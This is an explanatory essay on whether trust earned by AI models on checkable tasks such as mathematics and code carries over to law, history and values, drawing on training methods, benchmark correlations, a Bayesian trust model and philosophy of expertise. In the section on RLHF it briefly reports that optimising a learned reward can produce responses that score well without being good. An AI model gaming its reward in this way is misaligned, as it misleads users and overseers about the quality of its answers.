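# Transfer of trust from verifiable to unverifiable AI outputs

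## Checkable and uncheckable answers, and what it means to trust an AI

People can check some answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude far more easily than others. Trust transfer occurs when seeing a system perform one task changes how much a person trusts it on another. Researchers ask whether AI systems' success in mathematics and computer code, where a machine can check the answer, leads people to defer too much to the same systems on history, law, policy and values.

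A shop owner's invoicing program stops working. She pastes the code into an AI assistant, runs the corrected version, and the invoices print. That afternoon she asks the same assistant whether a supplier can enforce a contract clause that charges her a penalty for leaving early. The answer is clear and well organised, but she can't test it by running it, as she did with the code.

The corrected program is a verifiable output because an easy and reliable procedure can settle whether it is correct. Proof checkers are one such procedure, as are unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. The legal answer is an unverifiable output because checking it takes skill, time or money that she lacks. Other answers are unverifiable because people haven't agreed on a standard of correctness.

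### How developers train for each kind of answer

Whether answers can be checked determines how companies can train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly published models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which an automatic checker scores the responses.

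Their procedure starts with prompts that come with a checker. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the checker extracts the final number from a response and compares it with the known answer. The model writes responses to the prompts, and the checker gives each response a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. An optimisation algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly so that the rewarded responses become more probable, and the cycle starts again with fresh responses. With the reward set at 1, as in *Beyond Normalization* (2026), the training objective is

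$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that response, and r the checker's score, 1 or 0. The KL term measures how much the model differs from π_ref, the version before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

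The exact solution in *Beyond Normalization* implies that, at the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β). Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, which raises the success rate to about 65%. With β at 0.1, the factor exceeds 22,000 and wrong answers almost disappear. Real training falls short of this because it learns only from the responses the model happens to produce. In the basic update rule that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out, the reward multiplies each response's contribution, so a problem the model never solves contributes nothing. *CLIPO* (2026) also points out that a yes-or-no reward does not distinguish good intermediate steps from bad ones.

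Nobody can write such a checker for the contract question, or for a request to make a letter sound kinder. For these requests, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of which answers people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to score responses, on the assumption that the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry–Luce model), a lead of one point means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant on the objective above, with the learned score in place of r. Lambert and colleagues describe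 RLVR as the reverse swap, in which a checker replaces the learned reward model.

When a reward model replaces a checker, training rewards the answer that annotators would probably prefer instead of the correct final answer. These are the same when annotators can recognise a correct answer, but when they cannot, a persuasive wrong answer can score higher than a clumsy right one. Even the best learned score only approximates quality, and Liu and colleagues warn that optimising for it can produce responses that score well without being good, such as repetitive or overly long ones. They also note that a checker usually measures quality narrowly, and they treat the two methods as complementary.

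None of this proves that models are unreliable on questions about contracts or wars. They learn much of their law and history from text before reinforcement learning begins, and skill trained on mathematics may carry over to other work. In the smallest Tülu 3 model, at least, RLVR raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, while scores on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness fell by about a point or less.

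### The record in mathematics and code

The results in checkable fields are public and impressive. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of research-grade mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These are the company's own figures. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, now lists several once-standard mathematics and code tests as legacy on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

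Newer models have since overtaken Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Strong coding ability has also become cheap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. A shop owner with an ordinary subscription may therefore get results close to the best available.

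An answer key alone does not bring near-perfect scores. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a benchmark of hard professional tasks, including software engineering and law, on which the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on that benchmark later in November, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, still called it bad at software engineering. Factual recall is also far from perfect. The best result on AA-Omniscience, which measures knowledge and invented answers on a scale from −100 to +100, was 54 when Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) appeared. A user who generalises from the mathematics results may therefore be wrong about code as well as law.

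### Degrees of checkability

Even the printed invoices show the shop owner only that the program runs on this month's orders. She can still miss a rounding error in the tax on refunds, or a security hole that exposes her customers' addresses. Automatic checkers also accept some wrong answers, and they reject some correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) build corrections for both error rates into training.

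The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* breaks checkability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial, and a good set of tests does the same for code.

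The essay also claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence" as a result. The training methods above give that prediction some support. The essay's historical evidence is weaker. It notes that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that benchmarks without quick and agreed scoring would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

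Checkability depends on the person as well as the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search as easy to verify, since a user can click a link to see whether the page exists, but finding out whether the page supports the claim takes more than a click. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an online essay, argues that most household goods have faults that make their owners' lives worse but that the owners never notice because they do not know what to look for. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement, but people can indeed believe they have checked something when they have only looked at it. The preprint *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare* (Luberisse, 2025) proposes expressing differences in checkability between groups as a ratio, the expected work one group needs to verify a set of claims divided by the expected work another group needs to verify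 the same claims.

Three different obstacles can make an answer unverifiable.

One reason a user may be unable to check an answer is a lack of expertise. A mathematician can check a proof that means nothing to the person who asked for it. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, but the user still has to know that the formal statement matches what she meant. Anyone with access to a case database can find out whether a cited judgment exists, but it takes legal training to tell whether it supports the argument and whether a later court overruled it. The shop owner's contract question is mostly this kind of case, since a lawyer could give her a well-founded opinion.

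Time and cost can also make answers hard to check. Suppose an assistant forecasts that a cap on rents will reduce house-building over the next five years. Nobody can score the forecast until the five years are up. Even then, the cap's effect will be harder to establish than the number of houses built, because nobody can observe the same city without the cap. A court ruling would be the final check on the contract clause, but it may cost more than the penalty.

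The most fundamental obstacle to checking an answer is the lack of an agreed standard. Whether a city should put tenants' interests before landlords' is a value judgement, and experts who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it. The cause of a war is also partly a matter of judgement. Historians can establish when a government ordered mobilisation, but even with every document in front of them, they may disagree about how much weight to give that order relative to an alliance treaty signed years earlier.

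These obstacles also limit what researchers can measure. Researchers can pay experts to grade legal answers, and they can check forecasts by waiting for the outcome or by testing models on events that happened after training. In both cases they get a ground truth, the answer they accept as correct and score outputs against. They have no ground truth for value judgements, and "reliable" has no settled meaning for such judgements.

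### Trust, reliance and over-deference

Trust here means a person's belief about how likely a system is to be right on a given task. Reliance means acting on the system's output, regardless of that belief. The shop owner might doubt the legal answer but act on it because a lawyer costs too much, or believe it and still pay a lawyer to check it. A survey of how much people trust an assistant therefore measures something different from an experiment that records what they do with its advice.

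In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. They add that reliance is often partial. For example, someone might take one paragraph of an AI's advice and drop the rest. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, which is the case for nearly everyone who uses a language model.

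Over-deference is relying on a system more than its accuracy on that task warrants. It depends on the alternatives as well as the error rate. An assistant that is right 65% of the time is useful to someone who would otherwise toss a coin, but a poor guide for someone who can ask a lawyer. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* explains that a related term, automation bias, describes people who defer to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. The shop owner has no contradictory evidence, so she can over-defer without ignoring anything. Findings about operators who ignore a warning light may therefore not apply to her.

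Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If she is 90% confident in each of a hundred legal answers and 70 of them are correct, her confidence is 20 points too high. Her confidence has to match the assistant's accuracy on each kind of task. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of her programming requests and 65% of her legal questions, and she assumes 80% for everything. If she asks both kinds equally often, her estimate is correct on average, but she trusts the legal answers 15 points too much and the programs 15 points too little. A study that reports only average trust and average accuracy would not show her mistake.

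### Three claims to test separately

The worry about the shop owner combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The reliability claim is that AI models are right less often in fields where answers are hard to check than in mathematics and code. Researchers can test it without human users by scoring answers against a ground truth where one exists. The main difficulty is finding comparable scores across fields. A score of 98% on research mathematics and a score of 70% on a law exam come from tests of different difficulty, so the gap may reflect how hard the examiners made each test as much as how reliable the model is in each field.

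According to the transfer claim, people who see a system succeed at checkable tasks come to trust it more on uncheckable ones. An experimenter can test this by showing one group the system fixing programs, showing another group nothing or a failure, and then asking both how much they trust its legal answers. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether those answers are correct. The claim could be false even if people defer far too much on legal questions, since they might defer because the prose is fluent or because they have nobody else to ask. In that case, showing them less of the system's success with code would not make them defer less.

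The excess claim is that people transfer more trust than they should. Some transfer is reasonable because the same model reads the code and the contract, so its success with one is some evidence of its ability with the other. To show excess, researchers need to know how much trust rose and how much it should have risen. The second amount depends on how strongly ability in the two fields is correlated. Even if models are much worse at law than at code, people might transfer trust and still discount it enough. Value judgements have no accuracy figure, so an experiment can show that trust in them rose but cannot measure the excess.

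## What success in one field implies about another, in a probability model

A small probability model shows how much trust the shop owner should carry over from code to contracts. It uses mathematics as the checkable field and law as the other. All the inputs to the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

### Two accuracies that vary together

Suppose a user picks one AI model out of the many on offer. M is its accuracy in mathematics, meaning the share of questions it gets right, and L is its accuracy in law. She knows neither, but she has a rough idea of how AI models in general perform. Then she learns that this one's mathematics accuracy is m. Her expectation for its legal accuracy should become

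$$E[L \mid M=m]=\mu_L+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_L}{\sigma_M}\,(m-\mu_M)$$

The left side is the expected value of L for a model whose mathematics accuracy is m. On the right, μ_M and μ_L are the average accuracies of AI models in the two fields, and the standard deviations σ_M and σ_L measure how much models typically differ from those averages. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two accuracies are related. It is 1 if a model's standing in mathematics determines its standing in law, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and negative if models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other.

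The model's lead over the average in mathematics is m − μ_M, and dividing by σ_M expresses it in standard deviations. Multiplying by ρ shrinks the lead, because part of what makes a model good at mathematics doesn't help in law. Multiplying by σ_L converts the result into points of legal accuracy, and adding μ_L gives the estimate. The formula is exact if M and L jointly follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate, and it can be inaccurate near 100% because accuracy can't go any higher.

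Suppose average accuracy is 0.70 in both mathematics and law, the two spreads are equal, and the model scores 0.94 in mathematics, which is 0.24 above average. If ρ is 0.3, its expected accuracy in law is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.24, or about 0.77. If ρ is 0.8, it is about 0.89. A user who assumes the model is also 94% accurate in law expects 6 errors in every 100 answers. She should expect about 23 if ρ is 0.3, or about 17 more than she assumed, and about 11 if ρ is 0.8, or about 5 more.

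If ρ is 0.8, a user who ignores the mathematics result and leaves the legal estimate at 0.70 underestimates the model by 19 points, while a user who transfers everything is off by 5. In this example, the two errors are the same size when ρ is 0.5. Zero transfer is the right standard of rationality only if ρ is 0, so people who trust a model's legal answers more after watching it solve equations are not necessarily making an error.

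Acting on a wrong legal answer can cost the shop owner far more than paying a lawyer to confirm a right one. This difference in cost is a good reason to check answers more often before relying on them, but it gives her no reason to believe that the assistant is less accurate than the evidence suggests.

Expected legal accuracy depends on the average scores in both fields as well as on the correlation. If legal questions are harder and the average model gets only half of them right, then even with ρ at 1 the expected legal accuracy is 0.74, well short of 0.94. If instead the average model already scores 0.94 in mathematics, then m − μ_M is zero and the legal estimate stays at 0.70 whatever ρ is. Leading models now score near the top of many mathematics tests, so a near-perfect score distinguishes a model from older and smaller ones but barely from other leading models.

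The formula also requires knowing m, but most users have seen only a few answers. Suppose the standard deviation in each field is 0.10 and the user has checked 20 mathematics answers. Luck then causes about as much of the variation in scores as real differences between models do, so she should make only half the adjustment. After a single answer, she should make about a twentieth of it. One repaired invoicing program is therefore weak evidence about contracts, even if ρ is high.

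### How strongly real scores correlate

Researchers estimate correlations like ρ from the scores of many models on the same tests, with each model as one data point. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the sizes of the gaps between their scores.) The median is 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for tests from the same category. Using 0.68 as ρ in the example above gives an expected legal accuracy of about 0.86.

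Part of this agreement arises because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so a sample that spans those years will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures. For a user choosing among this year's models, the relevant ρ is the correlation across those models alone, which may be lower.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether models' scores on different tests correlate simply because newer models are better. He gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the eight tests with enough overlap, every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. He then took the 19 models with scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and science. For each test, he fitted a straight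 line of score against release date and measured how far each model was above or below it. These differences had an average correlation of 0.71 between tests, so most of the agreement is not simply due to newer models being better.

Krakauer mainly wants to know whether one underlying quantity could explain all the correlations. The idea comes from research on human intelligence, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers look for this quantity with methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If one sum captures most of the variation, they call it a general factor. In Krakauer's data it captured 90%, or 77% after he removed the time trend. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60%.

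Other teams also find a general factor, though its size varies with the tests and the method. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analyzed 29 models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the average correlation between tasks in that study at 0.56. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component captured only about half of the variation.

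These percentages are not values of ρ. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, a single factor captures 77% of the variation, and even with five unrelated tests it would capture at least 20%. Some pairs of tests can also be weakly correlated when the general factor is strong. Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, although very few models had scores on both.

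Even when scores in two fields are highly correlated, a single model's score in one gives only a rough estimate of its score in the other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from 10 companies, the correlation was 0.72. The fitted line predicts a science score of about 87% for a model that scores 80% on coding, with a 95% margin of 16 points either way. That range runs from 71% to above 100%, which is impossible, so the straight-line formula fails near the maximum score. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on coding but 9.1 points apart on science. Companies reported most of the scores themselves and may choose which results to publish.

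### Code and law

None of this gives the correlation the shop owner needs, because Epoch AI's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and Krakauer's core tests don't measure law separately.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, come closer. They gave models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which legal provisions applied. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governs many disputes about earlier events. They compared each model's score on these older-law cases with its published scores on three general tests, in science, academic problem-solving and programming. Scores on the general tests correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.97. Programming scores correlated with the legal scores at only 0.19, and the correlations for the other two tests were slightly lower. A ρ of 0.19 would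 raise the legal estimate in the example from 0.70 to only 0.75.

That figure is based on ten configurations, several of which are the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. One small model had the lowest programming score of the ten and the highest legal score. Without that model, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.64. The results are therefore consistent with either a weak or a fairly strong link between performance in programming and performance on this legal task.

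The experiment with hints is more informative. When Huang and colleagues reminded the models to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, the correlation with programming rose to 0.70. It reached 0.76 when they also added a short summary of the legal rules. They suggest that the models already had much of the knowledge and reasoning the task needs but did not apply them to a plainly worded question. If so, ρ depends on how people ask as well as on the model, and a user who doesn't know that the date matters won't think to add the reminder. Even with the fuller hint, the best of these configurations scored only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the court. With a high correlation, the shop owner could predict which assistant is better at law, but she still wouldn't know whether any of them is good.

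Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, are more sceptical. They tested six older models on 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 logic and probability problems, and concluded that legal and reasoning abilities are disconnected. Correlations between the two ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. But they calculated each correlation within a single model, using about seven data points, judging by the reported p-values. Such correlations can't show whether models that reason better are also better at law. Across the six models, the paper's average scores for law and reasoning correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to settle the question, but these scores don't support the claim that ρ is near zero.

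### Why a measured correlation may not carry over

All these correlations come from tasks that somebody can score. The shop owner wants to know about advice on her own contract. No answer key covers that advice, and it may require abilities that the scored tests miss. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) treats this gap mathematically. A set of benchmarks can fail to detect an ability because no test probes it, or because the models in the sample differ too little in it. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models and found that scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks but also measured something distinct. Many models that did well when the puzzles came as text did much worse when the same kinds of puzzle came as pictures.

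For value judgements, which have no ground truth, L is undefined, so the formula cannot give a right amount of trust at all.

The other reason for caution is that training can change ρ. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so improving it improves the model at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if a developer put most of its effort into mathematics and code, legal ability would still rise under the deep explanation and fall behind under the contingent one.

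Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation in the second-largest component of its data. Models that rank high on this component are good at multi-step tasks with software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because most of the top-ranking models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component is only borderline significant. Amin's data also suggest the contingent explanation, since the gain in science score associated with each extra point in coding differed about fivefold between companies, though some of these estimates used only four releases.

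Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened as companies began to specialise. It captured 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the next six months. He adds that the correlations left after removing the general factor are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and reads this as a sign that skills trade off against one another. Much of that pattern would appear even if they didn't. Subtracting something close to the average of five scores leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, and five such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average.

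In some cases, training has lowered one ability while barely changing others. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), further training on data about human behaviour significantly lowered scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, in six of eight small models, while scores on language tasks close to the training material barely changed. The loss was 25 points in the smallest model and 12 in a much larger one, so the effect may be weaker still in the systems people use every day. In law, the general-purpose GPT-4o scored 75% on *CHANCERY* (2025), a test of reasoning about company rules, while DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 59%. Both models are now old, and they differ in much besides their training in mathematics.

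These findings make a ρ of zero unlikely for scored tasks, but they don't establish its value for code and legal advice or justify a user in assuming that ρ is 1.

### Learning when most errors stay hidden

A user who starts with too much trust in an AI could correct it through experience. Whether she does depends on how many of the AI's errors she hears about and how she interprets the answers she gets no feedback on.

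Suppose she has transferred all her trust from mathematics, so that her prior, the estimate she holds before seeing any legal answers, is 0.94. Let it have the weight of 20 observations, which means that she holds it as firmly as if she had already seen 20 legal answers and found 94% of them correct. The assistant's true legal accuracy is 0.75. These inputs are again illustrative. If she then counts n further answers and believes that s of them were correct, her posterior, the updated estimate, is

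$$\frac{20\times 0.94+s}{20+n}$$

This is the standard Bayesian rule for estimating a success rate with a beta prior. If she gets feedback on all 100 answers, she counts 75 as correct and her estimate falls to 93.8/120, or 0.78. If she gets feedback on only 5 of the 100, picked at random, she will see 3.75 correct answers on average, and her estimate will fall only to 0.90. That is still 15 points too high, but at this rate of feedback she would reach 0.78 after 2,000 answers.

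Now suppose she treats every answer as correct unless something goes wrong, and she catches 5% of the errors. Of the 25 wrong answers, she catches 1.25 on average and counts the other 98.75 answers as successes. Her estimate rises to 0.98. More experience does not correct this, since the estimate approaches 0.99 as she sees more answers.

The starting weight affects the size of these changes but not their direction:

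| Weight of the starting belief | Feedback on all 100 answers | Feedback on 5 answers | Uncaught errors count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 20 observations | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 50 observations | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The calculation also assumes that the assistant's accuracy stays fixed, that its answers are independent of one another, that any feedback is correct, and that the user follows the updating rule exactly, which real people may not do. A company may update the assistant, for instance, which makes old experience a poor guide. But the rise to 0.98 depends mainly on her counting silence as success and catching few errors. With a true accuracy of 0.75, her trust rises above 0.94 only if she catches less than 24% of the errors. If she caught half of them, her estimate would be 0.89.

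The result for 5 answers assumes they were chosen at random. If the shop owner pays a lawyer to check only the answers that seem doubtful to her, the lawyer will probably find more errors than a random sample would contain, and the owner may trust the assistant too little. If she learns of mistakes only when a supplier takes her to court, she may not learn of the first one for years.

In principle she could allow for the errors she misses. If she knew that she caught only one error in twenty, she could count each one she caught as about twenty. But she has little evidence to work from, since in 100 answers there is a 28% chance that she catches no errors. She is also unlikely to know her catch rate, because measuring it would require the checks she can't do.

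It is reasonable to count code as correct when it causes no trouble. A broken program often fails in front of the person who runs it, so one that seems to work is probably at least roughly right. But a bad legal answer can go unnoticed for the whole life of the contract. Someone who learned to judge assistants by fixing invoices may bring this habit to legal questions along with her trust. If she does, the 100 legal answers that should correct her trust will increase it instead.

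## Philosophical arguments about trusting an expert outside a proven field

The shop owner cannot count the assistant's legal errors, but she has other evidence about how far to trust it. People have long had the same problem with doctors and lawyers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one, and philosophers still disagree.

### A novice's evidence about experts

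In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little about their field to judge between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to the novice because she can't tell whether most of the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some sign of greater expertise. He gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can do both without knowing more. Language models answer almost any question quickly and fluently, so the shop owner can learn very little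 from speed and fluency about whether a legal answer is right.

Suppose she puts the contract question to a second assistant and gets the same answer. Goldman uses probability theory to work out what a second opinion adds. Let H be the claim that the clause is enforceable, and let X and Y stand for the first and second adviser endorsing it. The support that the two endorsements give to H is

$$\frac{P(X\wedge Y\mid H)}{P(X\wedge Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X\wedge H)}{P(Y\mid X\wedge \neg H)}$$

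The larger this ratio, the more the agreement should raise her confidence. The first factor on the right is the support from the first adviser alone. The second factor is the probability that the second adviser agrees when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true of an adviser who follows the first 40% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong.

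If, for example, each assistant endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the owner starts out 50% confident in a claim, one endorsement raises her confidence to 80%. A second endorsement raises it to 94% if the assistants err independently, but leaves it at 80% if the second assistant always repeats the first. Assistants trained on much the same text probably share some of their mistakes, so the right figure may lie between the two.

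Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have a similar interest in the test scores they publish for their own models.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can use it without having the expert's knowledge, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can judge later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people can conclude that she has some special knowledge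 without learning astronomy themselves. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can see that it starts after a mechanic has worked on it.

Goldman adds that such successes are unlikely to be luck when a question has many possible answers. Someone guessing between yes and no is right half the time, so one correct verdict on whether a clause is enforceable only doubles the odds that an adviser knows the answer instead of guessing. Ten correct verdicts in a row multiply the odds by about 1,000, as does one correct answer to a question with 1,000 equally likely options. A broken program can be edited in countless ways, few of which would make it work, so the printed invoices are good evidence that the assistant didn't repair it by luck.

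But the record Goldman describes consists of earlier answers in the same field. He also extends trust from experts with proven records to the people they train or vouch for, and he admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. His account doesn't show that an adviser who is good at code is also good at contracts, so the shop owner needs a further reason to think so.

### Experts who leave their field

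Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and did not find the effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls people like Pauling, who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not, epistemic trespassers. He finds the same mistake in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates meets Athenians whose success in their own crafts has convinced them they are wise about most other important matters.

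Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. People most easily overstep their expertise on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, deciding whether a city should cap rents takes economics, law and a view about fairness. An economist who notices this can answer a narrower question instead, such as how earlier caps affected building, or make her answer conditional on what the other fields find. If she still answers the whole question, she should be less confident unless she has a good defence for going beyond her field.

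An expert judging a question outside her field might say that the other field's evidence isn't relevant, that her own evidence already settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks the first two defenses rarely work. Showing that a serious field's evidence is worthless usually takes some knowledge of that field, although people can reasonably dismiss astrology without such knowledge. And if her own evidence were conclusive, it would normally have ended the debate already.

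He tests the third defence against research on learning. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. The new task was very similar to the old one, and skills often fail to carry over when tasks differ more. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about war. Habits can also carry over when they shouldn't. When experimenters asked pupils the age of the captain of a ship with 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three quarters answered with a number.

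Ballantyne concludes that a good record in one field does not establish skill in another. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play it like Oscar Peterson, people should ask to hear him.

### How well trespassing describes an AI model

A language model learns from court judgments and history books as well as code, so no major field is entirely unfamiliar to it. Ballantyne objects that even experts whose skills carry over to another field still lack that field's evidence and background knowledge. This objection is much weaker against a model that has processed a large share of the published law. It still partly applies, because a model asked about a contract clause hasn't seen the emails in which the parties negotiated it and may not know about last month's ruling.

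Having evidence doesn't guarantee using it well. The models Huang and colleagues tested on Chinese civil cases chose the right law more often when reminded to consider the dates. They resemble the people who could solve the medical puzzle but not the military version. Still, experiments on schoolchildren can't settle how skills carry over in AI models, which learn very differently.

The pianist example fits AI better, because it concerns what the audience knows. Even if the assistant is excellent at law, the printed invoices aren't evidence of it. The shop owner's ignorance also makes the legal answers hard to judge. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argue that recognising a correct judgement takes the same knowledge as making one. He uses this to explain why trespassers stay confident, but it could equally explain why their listeners believe them.

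A blog post, *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), makes the opposite case, half in jest. It suggests finding the economists who believed that people settled the New World before the Clovis culture, when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever companies they recommend. If reasoning ability is general, people who judge evidence well in archaeology should also judge it well in economics. Scores on different tests do correlate across AI models, but the correlation only helps to rank the models against each other. Pauling may well have reasoned about vitamins better than most people and still worse than the doctors he contradicted. To decide whether to pay for legal advice, the shop owner needs to know how the assistant compares with a lawyer.

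Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the skills and evidence to form their own opinions more often than most philosophers allow. They add that outsiders need a good sense of whom to defer to. By that standard, an assistant that points out where courts disagree and when the owner needs a lawyer is a better adviser than one that gives the same verdict without this information. Ballantyne recommends working with a colleague from the other field who can test one's answer. Asking the assistant to check its own work is a poor substitute because it may repeat its mistake, like the blind follower in Goldman's formula.

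### The calibration problem for moral experts

The shop owner could at least pay a lawyer to check the contract answer, but it is harder to say who could check an answer about right and wrong. In the bioethics podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath, a philosopher, how anyone could identify a moral expert. She compared moral advice with weather forecasts. People who know no meteorology can find out which of two weather apps is more reliable by going outside to see whether it is raining. But suppose Peter Singer, who judges actions by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, disagree about a moral question as a result. A novice can only decide which of them is more reliable by using her own moral judgement, so she has no independent check.

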